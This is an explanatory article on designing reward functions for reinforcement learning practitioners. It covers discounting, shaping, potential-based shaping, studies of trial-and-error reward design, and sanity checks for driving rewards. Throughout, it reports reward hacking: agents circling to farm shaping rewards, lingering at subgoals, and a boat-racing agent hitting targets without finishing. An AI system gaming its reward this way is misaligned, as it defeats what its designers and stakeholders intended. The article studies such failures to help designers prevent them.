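# Simplifying reward specification in reinforcement learning for practitioners who are not reward-design experts

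## What a reward function does and why it is hard to write

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that grades what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Engineers have used it to beat the best human players at Go, steer stratospheric balloons and cool data centres. Part of its appeal is that the person in charge does not need to know how to solve the problem, only how to score attempts at it (Roy, 2024, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

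The reward function is the rule that produces the score. Researchers often don't have to write one, because the standard test problems already include it. A company that wants a robot to work in its own building has to write its own, and according to Roy, the choice of reward function largely determines whether the project works at all.

### A cart in a small warehouse

For example, a warehouse cart has to find its way from junction A to a loading dock. One-way aisles join four junctions in a ring, running from A to B to C to D and back to A. At C, a side turning leads to the dock, and a run ends when the cart gets there.

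The cart's position is the state. An action is a move the cart can make in that state. At C it can turn off or keep going, and everywhere else it can only keep going. The policy is the learned rule that picks an action in each state, and in this warehouse the only choice is what to do at C. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. For now, the reward function gives 10 for the move into the dock and 0 for every other move.

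The learning system tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first move, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If chance affects the outcome, the system maximises the average return. With γ at 0.99, a cart that turns off the first time it reaches C receives the reward of 10 on its third move, for a return of 0.99² × 10, or 9.80. One extra lap before docking lowers the return to 9.41, and a cart that never docks gets 0. The best policy is therefore to turn off at C.

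The discount factor, γ, keeps the return finite when a run can go on forever and favours getting rewards sooner, as Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field. With γ at exactly 1, the cart could do a hundred laps before docking and still score 10. If γ is too low, distant rewards barely affect the return. A common rule of thumb, which Roy repeats, is that the system looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.99 means roughly 100 steps. That may be a short time if the system makes many decisions a second. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides, Knox gives the example of a self-driving car that makes ten decisions a second. At 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away keeps only a tenth of its value, and one a minute away keeps almost none.

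### Three jobs for the author

A real warehouse would need more than a reward at the dock, and writing its reward function would take three pieces of work. The author chooses the reward features, which are the quantities to measure (time taken, collisions, battery charge, damage to the goods). The author also chooses the numbers, usually one weight per feature, which means deciding how many seconds of delay are worth one scratched pallet. After training, someone has to check the resulting behaviour. That check should use the task metric, the measure of success that people care about (undamaged pallets delivered per hour, say), which may differ from the reward used in training.

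Knox sketches a procedure in which the designer picks the simplest outcomes that separate success from failure, combines them in a formula with adjustable weights, tunes the weights until the formula ranks outcomes as the designer would, and then evaluates the result. He adds that the field has no established best practices yet.

The knowledge these jobs require is often split between people. The warehouse manager is the stakeholder, the person whose wishes the trained system should serve. She knows what a scratched pallet costs but may never have heard of a discount factor. The practitioner, who sets up and runs the training, has the technical knowledge but may lack hers. Even expert practitioners mostly choose their numbers by trial and error. Methods that simplify reward design relieve people of one or more of the three jobs.

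Choosing the numbers causes a surprising amount of trouble, though it looks like the easiest of the three. Roy attributes this to the way rewards accumulate over time, discounting, and competition between the parts of the reward, which together make the effect of any change hard to foresee. Even adding the same amount to every step can change the best policy. Knox points out that this is safe only if all runs from a given state have the same length, whereas multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the best policy. In the warehouse, run lengths vary. Suppose the practitioner adds 0.2 to every move. A cart that circles forever now collects 0.2/(1 − 0.99), or 20, while a cart that docks at the first opportunity gets 10.4, so the best policy changes from docking to driving in circles.

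### Why practitioners add rewards, and how it goes wrong

The reward at the dock is sparse, meaning it arrives only on success. Sparse rewards are easy to write but often hard to learn from, because the system gets no feedback until it happens to reach the goal. In a ring of four junctions, random driving will get there soon enough. If the route took twenty correct choices in a row, each between two aisles, random driving would succeed about once in a million tries. A dense reward gives feedback at most steps, which shows early on whether the system is improving.

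Practitioners therefore add rewards for intermediate progress to speed up learning, a practice that goes by the name of reward shaping. Suppose the practitioner declares junction B a waypoint and pays 1 each time the cart arrives there. B lies on the way to the dock, so the payment looks like harmless encouragement. But a lap takes four moves, and a cart that keeps circling passes B on its first move, its fifth, its ninth, and so on without end. Its return is

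1 + γ⁴ + γ⁸ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 25.4

A cart that docks on the first pass receives a reward of 1 at the waypoint and 9.80 for docking, a total of 10.80, and no reward after that. Circling gives the cart more than twice as much total reward as docking.

A smaller waypoint reward would fix this, but how much smaller depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, the waypoint reward can be up to about 0.40 before circling earns more than docking. At 0.999, that limit drops to about 0.04. At 0.9, the original reward of 1 does no harm, since circling earns only 2.9 and docking earns 9.1. A practitioner who raises γ to make the system plan further ahead can therefore break a working reward function without changing any of the rewards.

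The best-known real case comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which set out to train a system to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. The first experiments rewarded riding towards the goal but did not penalise riding away, and the bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in a set of seminar slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the problem to one in which every step has a penalty of 1, reaching the goal earns 100 and each step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. Circling is still the better strategy because, without discounting, repeating a lap with a positive total reward eventually earns more than any fixed reward for finishing. Murphy gives a football example, in which a bonus for making contact with the ball can teach a player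 to touch it repeatedly and ignore the match.

Knox concludes from such cases that a reward function should specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. A reward of −1 per move until the goal follows this rule, and its undiscounted return is the negative of the time taken. A reward of +1 for every move towards the goal breaks the rule, because the return then counts moves towards the goal, and a system can keep making those forever if it never arrives. For practitioners who still need shaping, he recommends writing the unshaped reward first and keeping the shaping in a separate function, so that they can plot both returns during training and see if one rises while the other falls.

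### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

There is a form of shaping that cannot create a profitable lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced it, and it works by giving every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. One can think of the potential as height on a map, with the goal on high ground. If a move takes the system from state s to state s′, the shaped reward is

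r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving uphill earns a bonus, and moving downhill costs it back. To see why this is safe, add up the bonuses over a run of n moves, discounting each one as the return does:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second contributes +γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes it away again. Everything in the middle cancels, and what remains is

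γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the run ends in a terminal state whose potential is zero, the first term is zero. If the run never ends, the first term approaches zero, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return, an amount that depends only on the starting state. Every policy gets the same addition, so the ranking of policies does not change.

In the warehouse, let the potential be minus the number of moves to the dock: −3 at A, −2 at B, −1 at C, −4 at D and 0 at the dock. These are the returns at γ = 0.99:

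| What the cart does | 10 at the dock only | Plus 1 per visit to B | Plus potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docks on the first pass | 9.80 | 10.80 | 12.80 |
| Does one extra lap, then docks | 9.41 | 11.38 | 12.41 |
| Circles forever | 0 | 25.38 | 3.00 |

The waypoint payment turns the order upside down. Potential-based shaping adds exactly 3 to every row.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, any change to the reward that does not have this form may produce a worse policy, unless the person writing the reward knows more about the task. The restriction on the formula is therefore necessary for a guarantee that holds for every task.

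In practice, the guarantee is limited because it concerns the best policy, and a finite training run may stop well short of that. Knox warns that users often overlook the proof's assumptions, such as that the system can store a separate value for every state, which large neural networks do not do. Whoever writes the reward must also supply the potential. According to Klassen, the ideal potential of a state is the best return obtainable from it. Knowing that return is close to having already solved the problem, though a rough estimate such as distance to the goal can serve. It is less clear how much potential-based shaping helps on a hard problem. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed. The potential-based terms were much less sensitive to changes of scale, which may well be more useful than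 faster learning to someone who is unsure what numbers to choose.

### Misspecified rewards and reward hacking

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so it also preserves any mistakes in the original reward function. A reward function is misspecified when its best policy is not the behaviour the person wanted. The waypoint reward was misspecified as soon as the practitioner wrote it down, before any training. Its numbers were wrong, but a reward function can also be misspecified because it measures the wrong things. Murphy uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of a system that is rewarded only for the number of paper clips, and whose best policy is to turn the world into a paper clip factory. If the warehouse reward has no term for collisions, adjusting the weights on the other terms cannot dependably prevent them.

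Reward hacking is behaviour that scores highly on the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. It usually follows from misspecification, but either can occur without the other. A weak learning method might never find that circling earns a higher return, and the flaw in the reward function would then go unnoticed. Roy notes that reward design appears to get harder as learning methods become more capable, and hidden flaws of this kind are a plausible reason. Reward hacking can also occur when the best policy is the intended one. If the waypoint gives a reward of 0.3, docking is the best policy, with a return of 10.1 against 7.6 for circling. But in a larger building, a system that found the circling route long before it found the dock might still keep circling.

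A correct reward function may not always exist. The reward hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions under which it holds. A person must be able to compare any two possible histories, and any two gambles between histories, and their preferences must follow a few consistency rules. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must not prefer C to A. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that some goals do not meet these conditions, because people may regard two outcomes as impossible to compare.

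Who is right about the reward hypothesis hardly matters to someone who has to write a reward function, because the hypothesis is only that suitable numbers exist, not what they are. Bowling and colleagues describe a procedure for constructing the reward function, but it requires the complete set of preferences as input, and nobody has that written down. The warehouse manager could not produce it, though she could probably say which of two particular runs she preferred.

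## How experienced practitioners design rewards by trial and error

Most practitioners write a reward function, train a policy, look at what it does and then change the numbers in the reward function. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 people from two Fortune 500 companies and two American research universities who had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their latest reward function by trial and error.

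Most of the survey's questions allowed several answers. Fifteen people had started from someone else's reward function, and ten had started by specifying a performance objective. Eighteen judged the result by watching the finished policy, 15 by plotting a performance metric during training, and only two by scoring example trajectories. Seven had found the policy exploiting a loophole and rewritten the reward to close it. When performance stalled, 13 changed the reward, while 11 changed the learning algorithm or its settings. Twenty-four people is a small sample, but designing rewards by trial and error seems to be widespread. An earlier review of reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, which Booth and colleagues cite, found trial and error in every publication it covered.

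Any simpler approach has to do better than trial and error. Booth and colleagues measured how well trial and error works, first with thousands of automated training runs and then by watching 30 people design a reward.

### The Hungry-Thirsty task

Both experiments use Hungry-Thirsty, a small simulated world that Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) introduced in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* to study how evolution might have shaped animals' rewards. The agent (the simulated creature that learns) lives on a square grid with a few internal walls. Food is in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. Eating relieves hunger for one step. Drinking relieves thirst, which has a one in ten chance of returning at each later step. The agent cannot eat while thirsty, so it has to go back and forth between the two corners to keep eating.

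In the version that Booth and colleagues used, a run lasts 200 steps. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, which is the same as the number of meals. The reward function consists of four numbers, [a, b, c, d]:

- a for a step on which the agent is hungry and thirsty
- b for hungry but not thirsty
- c for thirsty but not hungry
- d for neither

The reward function [0, 0, 1, 1] reproduces the task metric exactly, but others can speed up learning by penalizing thirst or hunger. Singh and colleagues searched 3,240 combinations and found that the best was [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5], which gives a hungry agent slightly more reward when it is not thirsty. Performance peaked when the first two numbers differed by 0.04, and only a narrow range around that gap beat the best reward functions that ignored thirst. Some reward functions outside that range rewarded not being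 thirsty so much that the agent drank plenty and ate little.

### Rewards that work in only one setup

A practitioner who tunes a reward function by trial and error tests it with a particular algorithm and settings. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfit if it beats an alternative in the setups where the designer tested it but does worse than that alternative across a wider range. The term comes from ordinary machine learning, where a model can fit its training data well but do badly on new data.

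To look for overfitting, they gave each of the four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1 and discarded combinations that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return from every action in every state. They then repeated this with different discount factors (0.99, 0.8 and 0.5) and different learning rates, which set how far each new experience shifts the estimates. The score was always the task metric summed over all of training.

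Some reward functions did well in one setup and very badly in another. In a follow-up with 1,000 new runs per setting, [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] produced about 47 meals per run at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 6 at 0.99. In contrast, [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] did better at a higher discount factor, with about 50 meals at 0.99 and 5 at 0.5.

Such cases could be rare, so Booth and colleagues also ranked all 5,196 reward functions in each setup and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The values were between 0.04 and 0.12, so knowing which rewards worked well at one discount factor or learning rate barely helped predict which would work well at another.

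Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks (A2C, DDQN and PPO) on 107 hand-written reward functions. With the reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN averaged 46 meals per run and A2C almost none. After thirty more runs, the averages were roughly 28 and 3. The rankings for PPO and A2C agreed slightly, with a tau of 0.25, and tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 for the other five pairs of algorithms.

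Part of this disorder is probably noise. Each ranking is based on ten runs per reward function, so luck partly determines which of the thousands of candidates ranks first. The shrinking gap between DDQN and A2C looks like an example. But noise cannot explain a difference between 47 meals and 6 that persisted over 1,000 runs.

The detailed results also suggest that practitioners can sometimes do well without tuning the reward. The best reward function at a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. In follow-up runs at a discount factor of 0.5, it matched the reward function that had come first there. At 0.8, it beat the one that had come first by about 54 meals to 44. This reward function ignores thirst. It is the task metric multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05, and since every run has the same length, neither change affects the best policy. For PPO and A2C, the unmodified task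 metric [0, 0, 1, 1] came first among all 107 reward functions. Staying close to the task metric did not always work best, though. At the higher learning rate, the rescaled version produced 27 meals, against 38 for the best alternative.

Overfitting also undermines research that compares algorithms. If a team tunes the reward function on its own algorithm and then runs a competing algorithm on the same reward, the comparison favors the team's algorithm. The same problem arises when researchers remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it matters. Performance may fall only because they tuned the reward with that component in place.

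### Thirty people design a reward

For their second experiment, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four American research universities. Participants counted as experts if they had researched reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates, so the experts were trained in reinforcement learning but not necessarily experienced with it.

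Each participant had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud. The software plotted the task metric separately from the return under the participant's reward function, and it could replay any trained agent. Participants received $40, plus a $10 bonus if their submission ranked in the top ten on the task metric. The first 12 struggled on a 6 × 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

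The researchers checked whether each submitted reward function encoded the task by computing its best policy with an exact planning method, then comparing the number of meals that policy achieves with the number achieved by the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. Because the check doesn't involve training, it separates a wrong reward from unlucky learning. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners at the easiest distance, but only 14 passed when they were as far apart as possible. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward function whose best policy was not the one they wanted, even though the grid had at most 36 squares and the goal was stated in plain words at the top of the screen.

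To measure overfitting, Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward function each participant had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C at standard settings. They counted a participant as having overfitted if an earlier reward function beat the final choice by at least 20,000 meals over 5,000 runs, or four meals per run, with any one of the three algorithms. Fifteen of 22 participants (68%) met this criterion. That figure covers only participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, not all 30 in the study. The criterion is also easy to meet, because an earlier reward function has to win with only one of the three algorithms. When they compared averages over the three algorithms instead, the share fell to 11 of 24 (46%).

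Some individual differences were much larger than the threshold. One participant, P20, tried a reward function that gave about 28 meals per run with DDQN, then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave 0.2.

Participants in this study didn't need to shape the reward, since all the available algorithms could learn from the task metric alone, but 97% of them did. They each tried four reward functions on average. Half of them named a specific mistake before making a change, while others guessed. P28, for example, explained one number by saying "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value".

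### Why a sensible ranking of states fails

Booth and colleagues used the recordings to trace most of the invalid rewards to a habit of scoring each state by how good it seemed. Participants did this in 83% of sessions, giving the best of the four states a high number and the worst a low one. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits each state. A learning algorithm maximises the return, so a mildly good state that the agent can occupy forever may be worth more than an excellent one that takes effort to reach. Earlier work by Knox and Stone, which the paper cites, found the same short-sightedness in people without technical training who taught a system by giving it feedback.

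Suppose a designer writes [−1, 0.9, 0.95, 1]. The ranking looks right, since being hungry and thirsty is worst, being neither is best, and an agent that has just eaten always scores higher than one that hasn't. But because all runs last 200 steps, subtracting the same amount from every number doesn't change the best policy, and subtracting 0.9 gives [−1.9, 0, 0.05, 0.1]. With these numbers, an agent that stands at the water and drinks gets 0 per step. A meal adds at most 0.1, and each thirsty step on the way back to the water subtracts 1.9.

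An agent that reaches the food without getting thirsty can expect to eat ten meals by the time it gets thirsty. The first nine earn 0.1 each and the last earns 0.05, because the agent is thirsty by then, for a total of 0.95. Even if the food is only three moves away, walking back to the water reduces its reward by 5.7, so the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat.

The original numbers lead to the same conclusion. Drinking forever earns 0.9 per step. The alternative is a cycle in which the agent walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty, walks back and drinks. With the food three moves away, an average cycle lasts 13.71 steps, of which the agent spends 2.98 hungry and thirsty, 3.44 hungry but not thirsty, 0.73 thirsty but not hungry, and 6.56 neither. The average reward per step is

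(−1 × 2.98 + 0.9 × 3.44 + 0.95 × 0.73 + 1 × 6.56) / 13.71 ≈ 0.54

These figures are long-run averages without discounting. They assume that an agent that drinks at every step never gets thirsty, and that otherwise it gets thirsty with probability 0.1 after each move or meal. They also assume that the agent takes the shortest route and turns back as soon as it is thirsty. The table shows results calculated the same way for five reward functions at the shortest and longest distances on the 4 × 4 grid.

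| Reward function | Drinking forever | Eat-and-drink cycle, 3 moves apart | Eat-and-drink cycle, 9 moves apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 1, 1], the task metric | 0 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| [−1, 0.9, 0.95, 1], the example | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], participant P23 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], participant P25 | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5], Singh and colleagues | −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

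Under P23's reward function, the cycle earns more reward at three moves and drinking earns more at nine, which agrees with what Booth and colleagues found by exact planning. P23 submitted a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, although they had warned aloud that a positive reward for that state would lead the agent to collect rewards at the water. P25 ranked the states one by one, and Booth and colleagues report that the best policy for the resulting reward is to drink indefinitely. By the arithmetic here, the two policies are nearly tied at three moves, and drinking earns much more at nine.

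Distance matters because a longer walk means more steps spent thirsty and fewer successful trips. The agent becomes thirsty before its first meal on 27% of trips when the walk is three moves, and on 61% when it is nine. For the example reward to favour the cycle, its second number would have to drop from 0.9 to below about 0.42 at three moves, and below about −0.27 at nine. Because these limits depend on the length of the walk, a designer could not find them by thinking about how good it is to be hungry but not thirsty.

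### Paying for a means as if it were an end

Water in this task is useful only for getting food, but the example reward gives credit for it as if it were valuable in itself. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that even a slight mistake of this kind can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

Their proof uses a world with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε (epsilon) at each step and arrives at a subgoal, where the reward is −1. There it can stay, or move on to the goal and collect a large reward M, after which it returns to the common state. The best policy always moves on, and its average reward per step is

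ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

With ε at 0.01 and M at 100, this comes to 0.97.

Now suppose the designer sets the reward for the subgoal to 5, a twentieth of the reward for the goal, instead of −1. Staying at the subgoal then earns 5 per step, while moving on earns only about 1.03 per step because each visit to the goal means waiting about a hundred steps in the common state. The best policy under the written reward is therefore to stay at the subgoal forever. That policy earns −1 on every step when judged by what the designer wanted, which is the worst any policy can do in this world.

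A much smaller reward would have the same effect. In the extended version of the paper, Marklund and colleagues (2025) show that if the common state earns 0, staying at the subgoal earns more exactly when the subgoal's reward exceeds ε/(1 + ε) times the goal's reward. In this example, that threshold is 0.99, or about 1% of M.

The main theorem concerns a more general error, in which a designer rewards promising states and so mixes value into the reward. In the paper, the value of a state is the total reward that an agent can expect to collect from there onwards, relative to the long-run average. The written reward is a blend, with weight 1 − β on the true reward and weight β on the value. Shifting or rescaling the blend makes no difference. For any β above zero, the best policy under the blend stays at the subgoal forever if M is large enough and ε is small enough. It is sufficient that ε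 < β/3 and M > 9/β². For a blend with 10% value, that means ε below about 0.033 and M above 900.

The theorem applies only to the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They also concede that a real reward function is unlikely to be an exact blend of this kind. They expect trouble when the agent cannot collect the big reward often and can linger in a state that is promising but poorly rewarded in itself. The water in Hungry-Thirsty is such a state, and the agent can collect the big reward less often as the food gets further away. A well-known practical case is a boat-racing game in which the designers rewarded the agent for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to drive in circles, repeatedly hitting the same targets without finishing a lap.

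Potential-based shaping avoids this trap, but a person who simply gives each state a score has no such protection.

### Making trial and error safer

All the evidence here about how people design rewards comes from one small gridworld, Hungry-Thirsty. The participants had an hour, and most were students. On a real project, people have weeks and colleagues, but they also have more than four numbers to set and usually no exact planning method for checking whether the reward is valid. Hungry-Thirsty has a task metric that everyone can agree on, whereas Booth and colleagues point out that such a metric is often hard to specify. The 53% and 68% are therefore poor estimates of failure rates in industry. But people are likely to make the mistake of scoring states one at a time there too, since any algorithm that maximises return adds up rewards over time.

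Booth and colleagues advise practitioners to define two reward functions, in line with Knox's advice to keep shaping in a separate function. The first defines the problem and should not change during tuning. The second should be tuned, like the discount factor and the learning rate. Practitioners should compare versions of the second by their return under the first, because returns from different reward functions are not on the same scale. In the survey, six people had plotted the return from a reward function they were still changing.

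The results also support trying the task metric as the reward before adding shaping. If learning stalls and shaping becomes necessary, practitioners can catch the worst errors before training starts by spending a few minutes calculating what some simple policies would earn, including one that stays at each subgoal forever. The policy the stakeholder wants should earn the most in the hardest layout the system will face. Eleven of the 30 participants wrote a reward function that passed in the easiest layout and failed in the hardest.

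A practitioner who later changes the discount factor, learning rate or algorithm should test the reward function again. It also helps to include earlier candidates in the new test, because many participants had discarded a reward function better than the one they submitted. The best candidates should be run more times than in the first round, so that the final choice doesn't depend on luck. This much testing was practical in Hungry-Thirsty, where the neural-network algorithms trained an agent in three to eleven minutes. On a robot or in a large simulator, a practitioner may be able to test only two or three alternative setups. The discount factor is a reasonable setting to vary first because it directly changes which policy is best.

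Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a complete statement of it. A practitioner can also ask the stakeholder to rank a few complete runs, then check whether the reward function ranks them in the same order. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how closely the two rankings agree.

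## Checking a reward by ranking whole trajectories

Training is a slow way to find out that a reward function is wrong. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent for the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7 takes about ten days to train on a data-centre graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Computing the return of a single run takes almost no time, and the run can come from a trained policy, a human driver or a sketch on paper. The practitioner can rank several runs by their returns and compare that ranking with the stakeholder's.

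Knox defines a reward function as perfectly aligned if it ranks outcomes in the same order as the stakeholder would, including uncertain outcomes such as a 90% chance of arriving safely and a 10% chance of crashing. This definition doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, so a practitioner who checks a reward this way does not risk fitting it to one algorithm.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

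Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, proposed eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They studied ten of the papers in depth, largely by writing to the authors. Failing any of the first four checks means the reward function has a problem, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

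| Check | Sign of trouble | Published driving rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| 2. Preference order | People agree that one run is better, but the other has the higher return | 7 of 9 failed |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Driving earns more than staying parked even when crashes are unacceptably frequent | 9 of 9 failed |
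| 4. Loopholes | Trained policies show a pattern of bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases, one mild one |
| 5. Missing features | The reward leaves out an outcome that people care about | No count |
| 6. Redundant features | Two features measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to improve training results | 8 of the 8 whose authors described their process |
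| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as the discount factor or when a run ends | 9 of 10 |

The shaping rewards encouraged habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, but these habits are wrong in some situations. One paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues studied eight papers with shaping in depth, and none kept the shaping separate from the true reward. One team reported that its cars took poor racing lines because the reward held them to the middle of the track, which is the mild loophole in the table.

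For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a run in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Presumably every stakeholder would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions that could be checked this way gave the crash a higher return.

Designers can easily make this mistake when they reward progress. In an illustration by Knox, a car earns 1 for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 for crashing at the end, so its return is 3, while the parked car's is 0. One of the seven published reward functions, by Min and colleagues (2019), gives up to 1 per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed offset the penalty for a crash.

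*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also covers autonomous driving, found no other comprehensive method for validating reward functions. It objects that the eight checks have to be done by hand, and that nobody can manually verify whether a reward encourages any undesired behaviour in real traffic. It suggests software that generates critical traffic scenarios as a first step towards automation. The objection is fair for open-ended checks, such as the search for loopholes. But comparing a crash with a parked car takes a few lines of arithmetic, and that check exposed a serious flaw in most of the rewards.

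### How many crashes a reward function allows

Two of the nine reward functions put the parked car ahead of the crash. To test them further, Knox and colleagues worked out how risky driving could become before it earned less than staying parked. They call the break-even probability an indifference point. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds, the indifference point is the p for which

return from parking = p × return from success + (1 − p) × return from a crash

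*How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives* (Knox and MacGlashan, 2024) gives a driving example in which a successful trip returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. These returns rank the three outcomes correctly. If p is the probability of a successful trip, driving and parking have the same expected return when 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 5/6. Driving therefore has the higher expected return whenever the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so driving it scores higher than parking it, even though hardly anyone would get in.

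To compare the indifference point with human driving, Knox and colleagues convert it into distance. A crash rate of one in six means five complete trips and one half-finished trip per crash, or 5.5 trip lengths. If a trip is 10 km, that is one crash every 55 km. They then use two groups of American drivers as rough limits on what society tolerates: 16- and 17-year-olds, who may legally drive, and drunk drivers, who may not. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver and still be acceptable.

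One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply. The figure for drunk teenagers is rough, because Knox and colleagues got it by multiplying the teenage crash rate by a general estimate of the added risk from alcohol. But the gap is 2,000 times, so even a large error in that figure would not make the reward functions acceptable.

The same equation can set the penalty. If the stakeholder will accept one crash in 100,000 trips and a success is worth 10, the crash penalty has to be about a million. A penalty that large can cause trouble in training because some software clips every reward to a fixed range, and Knox lists clipping among the traps for designers. If the range is −1 to 1, a success earns 1 and a crash earns −1, so driving has a positive expected reward until the car crashes on half its trips.

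A severe collision penalty may also teach a car that still drives badly that staying still is safest. Some would therefore keep the penalty low so that the car gets driving experience, but Knox and colleagues argue that the true reward should not depend on how well the car currently drives. They suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

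Knox and colleagues calculated their returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted rewards in training. The discount factor can change the indifference point considerably. Suppose the trip in the example takes 200 steps, the crash comes at step 100 and the discount factor is 0.99. The crash then reduces the return by 18.5 and arriving adds only 1.35, so the break-even crash rate falls from one in six to about one in fifteen. It is worth calculating this rate both with and without discounting.

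A stakeholder can take part in these checks more easily if the return has a meaning they understand, and Knox recommends designing rewards this way where possible. With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, for example, the average return is the probability of winning. For driving, Knox and colleagues propose measuring rewards in money. A warehouse manager may have no opinion about a penalty of 50, but she can judge whether a collision cancels out the value of five deliveries.

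### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Knox calls the search for mismatched preferences the most powerful method he knows for finding a misaligned reward. But a mismatch only shows that something is wrong. A practitioner with two imperfect reward functions also needs to know which is closer to what the stakeholder wants, and whether the latest change helped.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient turns the comparison into a score between −1 and 1. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced it. Some earlier measures also gave a score, but they compared the reward function with a correct one, which a practitioner does not have. The coefficient needs only a person's ranking of some trajectories, or their preferences between pairs of them. It is a version of Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement that Booth and colleagues used to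 compare rankings of reward functions:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

- P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order
- Q is the number they put in opposite orders
- X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function
- Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking

The driving example has four items if it includes the gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. The returns are 10 for success, 4 for the gamble, 0 for parking and −50 for the crash. A person would probably rank parking above the gamble but otherwise keep the same order. Four items make six pairs, and the two rankings match on five and differ on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

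Raising the crash penalty to 90 lowers the gamble's average return to 0, the same as parking. Now five pairs agree and one is tied under the reward function, so the score is 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91. At a penalty of 100, the gamble's average return is lower than parking's, and the score reaches its maximum of 1.

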